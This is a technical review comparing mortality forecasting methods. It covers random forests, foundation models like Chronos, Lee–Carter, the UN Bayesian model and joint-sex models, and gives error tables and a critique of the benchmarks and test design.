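Petnehazi and colleagues compared 13 methods on 50 data sets from the Human Mortality Database, with 111 ages in each. Their most accurate method was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases into groups with similar histories and predicts a new case's outcome as the average for its group. The team trained one forest of 100 trees on all populations and ages, using the previous 16 years' death rates as inputs.

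Petnehazi and colleagues also tested two foundation models, Chronos and TimesFM, which are large neural networks trained on many kinds of time series. Chronos converts the values of a series into a fixed set of symbols and predicts the next symbol, much as a language model predicts the next word. In a zero-shot forecast, the network receives a country's past death rates but has not been trained on mortality data. The researchers also fine-tuned one version of Chronos by training it further on death rates.

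The accuracy measure is the symmetric percentage error, which usually divides the size of the error by the average of the forecast and the actual rate. The table gives its median over all ages and populations.

| Method | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 7.7 | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | 9.9 | 12.1 | 14.7 |
| Chronos, zero-shot (three sizes) | 7.8–8.1 | 11.9–12.6 | 20.3–22.9 |
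| Neural network trained on death rates (LSTM) | 9.2 | 12.2 | 20.6 |
| Lee–Carter with three components | 9.6 | 13.0 | 18.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 10.9 | 13.9 | 19.4 |
| ARIMA | 11.4 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| TimesFM, zero-shot | 11.4 | 15.5 | 23.8 |
| Lee–Carter | 14.1 | 16.5 | 20.5 |

The random forest's error was about a third lower than exponential smoothing's at the 10- and 20-year horizons. Zero-shot Chronos did well at five years but was less accurate than exponential smoothing at 20 years. Fine-tuning cut the small Chronos model's 20-year error from 22.9% to 14.7% but raised its five-year error from 7.8% to 9.9%.

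The two most accurate methods at 20 years were both trained on death rates from many populations. This may explain how a random forest can forecast a falling rate even though it can only average outcomes from its training data. A death rate that is new for 60-year-olds in one country may already appear in the data for 50-year-olds, or for another country. But pooling populations is not enough by itself, since the LSTM network was trained on the same data and did no better than Lee–Carter at 20 years.

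The size of the random forest's advantage is uncertain because the simple benchmarks it was compared with were weak. The study has no random walk with drift at each age, and it apparently applied exponential smoothing to death rates rather than their logarithms. If a child death rate of 0.0002 falls by 0.00001 a year, a straight-line forecast reaches zero after 20 years, and the study replaces that zero with one death per million. If the actual rate is then 0.0001, the symmetric error is 196%, close to the maximum of 200%. Such errors would help explain why the mean error at 20 years was 38.9% for exponential smoothing, twice its median, compared with 18.6% for the random forest.

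Lee–Carter probably had a different handicap, a jump-off error, which matters most at short horizons. Consistent with this, using three components instead of one reduced its median error by 4.6 percentage points at five years but by only 2.0 at 20.

A random walk did compete directly with a foundation model inside Lee–Carter, where Petnehazi and colleagues changed only the method that forecasts the yearly index:

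| Method for the index | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, as in the original method | 14.1 | 16.5 | 20.5 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 14.0 | 16.9 | 21.1 |
| Chronos, largest version | 14.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 |

The choice of model barely affected accuracy at a five-year horizon, but at 20 years the random walk was the most accurate and Chronos was five percentage points worse.

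These results come from a single test period for each horizon, the last 5, 10 or 20 years of each data set. In 37 of the 50 data sets, that period extends into 2020 or later. Higher death rates during the pandemic favoured methods that forecast little improvement, especially in the five-year test.

Petnehazi and colleagues also warn that some information may have leaked from the test years into the training data. They trained the forest and the other mortality-specific models on everything except the last 20 years of each data set. Because the data sets end in different years, one country's training data can cover another's test years. The dates suggest this had little effect. The latest training year was 2003, so no five-year test overlaps with the training period, and only two ten-year tests do, both for New Zealand populations whose data end in 2008. A 20-year test that ends in 2021 overlaps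 by two years.

The ranking doesn't apply directly to life expectancy, because the study gives every age equal weight and does not score life expectancy forecasts. A 1% error in adult death rates changes life expectancy by roughly 0.1 years, so if all the errors were in the same direction, the 20-year median errors would imply a life expectancy error of about 1.3 years for the random forest and 1.9 for exponential smoothing. The true figures could be much smaller, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Petnehazi and colleagues also found that traditional methods sometimes matched machine learning at older ages, where most deaths occur.

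Other recent tests of machine learning cover much shorter horizons. *Climate-Driven Mortality Forecasting Using Deep Learning* trained three neural networks on regional data, including climate data, for 1990–2014 and tested them on 2015–2019. The two best networks had average squared errors about 24% lower than Lee–Carter's, so their typical errors were about 13% smaller. The third network's average squared error was only 2% lower.

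*Gradient boosted multi-population mortality modelling with high-frequency data* (2025) forecast only 1 to 12 months ahead. It combined the Li–Lee model with gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. In 30 countries, the combination was more accurate on average than four other statistical models, including Li–Lee alone. At the oldest ages, Li–Lee alone did about as well.

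### The model behind the United Nations projections

The United Nations method rests on a Bayesian model that Raftery and colleagues published in 2013. It makes the expected gain over the next five years a double-logistic function of current life expectancy, e. In a simplified notation:

gain(e) = k / (1 + exp(−(e − a)/s)) + (z − k) / (1 + exp(−(e − b)/r))

The first term raises the gain towards k as life expectancy passes a. The second lowers it from k towards z as life expectancy passes b, and s and r control how gradual the two changes are. Suppose k = 3, z = 0.6, a = 45, b = 68 and s = r = 3. The expected five-year gain is then:

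| Current life expectancy | Expected gain over five years |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 years |
| 60 | 2.8 years |
| 70 | 1.4 years |
| 80 | 0.64 years |
| 90 | 0.60 years |

Gains slow sharply as life expectancy rises from 60 to 80 years but hardly change after that. For a country with high life expectancy, the model is therefore close to a random walk with drift, except that the drift is estimated partly from other countries' data.

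Shang compared this model with the multilevel functional model in 16 countries, using data up to 1979. The table gives the average error in life expectancy at birth, in years.

| Horizon | Women: functional | Women: Bayesian | Men: functional | Men: Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.08 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 10 years | 1.58 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 20 years | 2.44 | 0.98 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
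| 30 years | 3.57 | 1.20 | 3.20 | 3.36 |

For women, the Bayesian model was more accurate than the functional model in all 16 countries, and its error after 30 years was about a third as large. Its average interval score was 5.8, compared with 18.5 for the functional model. For men, each model was more accurate in eight countries. The functional model had a slightly lower average error for men after 30 years, but only because of the Netherlands, where its error was 1.62 years and the Bayesian model's was 4.90. Without the Netherlands, the average error is 3.31 years for the functional model and 3.25 for the Bayesian model.

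Shang suggests that the Bayesian model did well because it forecasts life expectancy directly rather than through death rates, and because it uses prior information. A random walk with drift on life expectancy is also direct but uses no prior information, so including one would have helped to show which reason mattered. The earlier test by Shang and colleagues allows a very rough comparison. In that test, the random walk with drift fitted from 1950 had a ten-year error of at least 0.77 years for women. The Bayesian model's error of 0.72 years is not clearly better, though the countries and starting years differ.

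*Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* tested a new version of the United Nations model over horizons of up to 50 years. The paper's main subject is the flow-field model, another model that learns from many countries. It summarizes each country's death rates in five scores and assumes that all countries follow roughly the same path as mortality falls. It uses other countries' data to estimate how fast a country moves along that path from its current level of mortality. The test covered 48 countries, with forecasts starting from every tenth year. Errors are in years of life expectancy, and a positive bias means the forecasts were too low.

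| Method | Average error, 1–5 years ahead | Average error, 26–50 years ahead | Bias, all horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow field | 2.98 | 5.01 | −1.1 |
| Lee–Carter | 1.47 | 6.01 | +3.2 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | 1.09 | 6.79 | +3.5 |
| United Nations model, new version | 1.10 | 7.13 | −3.3 |

The flow-field model was the most accurate at long horizons but by far the least accurate at first. Its error was three years within the first five years of the forecast, so large that a forecast of no change would probably have done better. Over all horizons, Lee–Carter had the smallest average error, at 3.8 years compared with 4.1 for the flow field.

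The long-horizon result also benefits from hindsight. For each country, the flow-field model learned from all available years in the other 47, including years after the forecast began. A forecast for France from 1960 could use data from Italy and Sweden from decades later. Lee–Carter and Hyndman–Ullah used only the country's own past. The test did not include a random walk with drift on life expectancy or on death rates at each age.

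The United Nations model did much worse here than in Shang's test, and its long-horizon forecasts were far too high. The countries and starting years differ, and the new version does not use the United Nations' own data. The paper attributes the bias to the model's failure to capture the narrowing gap between women's and men's life expectancy. But forecasting too wide a gap would make the forecasts for men too low, so the cause remains unclear.

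### Forecasting women and men together

The multilevel model is one of several joint methods, which give women and men a shared trend so that their forecasts do not diverge. Shang's 16-country study also compares two separate-sex models with their joint versions. One of the separate-sex models, the functional model, is the Hyndman–Ullah method. Its joint version, the product-ratio method, forecasts the product and ratio of women's and men's death rates and assumes that the ratio returns to a long-run average. The table gives the average error in life expectancy over horizons of 1 to 30 years.

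| Model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter, separate | 2.33 | 3.04 |
| Li–Lee, joint | 3.00 | 1.92 |
| Hyndman–Ullah, separate | 1.53 | 3.06 |
| Product-ratio, joint | 2.19 | 1.91 |

In both pairs, joint forecasting reduced the error for men by more than a year and increased it for women by about 0.7 years. The shared trend raised the men's forecasts, which were too low, and lowered the women's.

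Bergeron-Boucher, Canudas-Romo and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling and forecasting sex differences in mortality*, tried to keep the benefit for men without the drawback for women. They forecast women's death rates with any model, then multiply them by a forecast male-to-female ratio to get men's rates. The ratio has one yearly index below age 45, where accidents explain much of men's higher mortality, and another from 45 upwards, where cancer matters more. Both indexes eventually level off, so men's death rates keep falling as long as women's do.

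The study fitted the models to data from 1960–1998 and forecast 1999–2013 in 18 countries. For men, one of the five versions of the sex-ratio method was the most accurate in 15 countries. These versions made up a third of the models tested for men, so if all the models had been equally good, one of the five would have been the most accurate in about six countries. For women, a model that treated the sexes separately was the most accurate in ten countries.

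Pascariu (2018), in *Modelling and forecasting mortality*, a doctoral thesis, reports a similar test of the double-gap model. This model forecasts the record for women's life expectancy, then each country's distance from the record, and finally the gap, G, between women and men. While women's life expectancy is between 75 and 86 years, the gap follows:

G(t) = 0.213 + 0.822G(t−1) + 0.160G(t−2) − 0.027 × (women's life expectancy − 75)

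In the United States in 2014, women's life expectancy was 81.5 years and the gap was 4.8 years. If the gap had also been 4.8 years in 2013, the equation would give 4.75 years for 2015. The last term grows as women live longer, so the gap narrows faster. Once women's life expectancy passes 86 years, the gap follows a random walk without drift.

Pascariu tested the double-gap model against Lee–Carter in 38 populations, using forecasts that started in 1985, 1990, 1995 and 2000 and ran to 2014. For men's life expectancy at birth, the average error was 2.1% with the double-gap model and 2.7% with Lee–Carter. Lee–Carter's forecasts for men were 1.7 years too low on average, while the double-gap model had almost no bias. For women, Lee–Carter was more accurate, with an error of 1.1% compared with 1.4% for the double-gap model.

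The life expectancy gap between men and women was narrowing in most rich countries during all these tests, which favoured methods that let men catch up. A random walk with drift on men's life expectancy, fitted from about 1970 when their gains sped up, might have removed much of the same bias, but none of the three studies included one. The choice of model makes a large difference to long forecasts. For US men in 2050, Pascariu forecasts a life expectancy of 85.9 years with the double-gap model and 81.6 with Lee–Carter.
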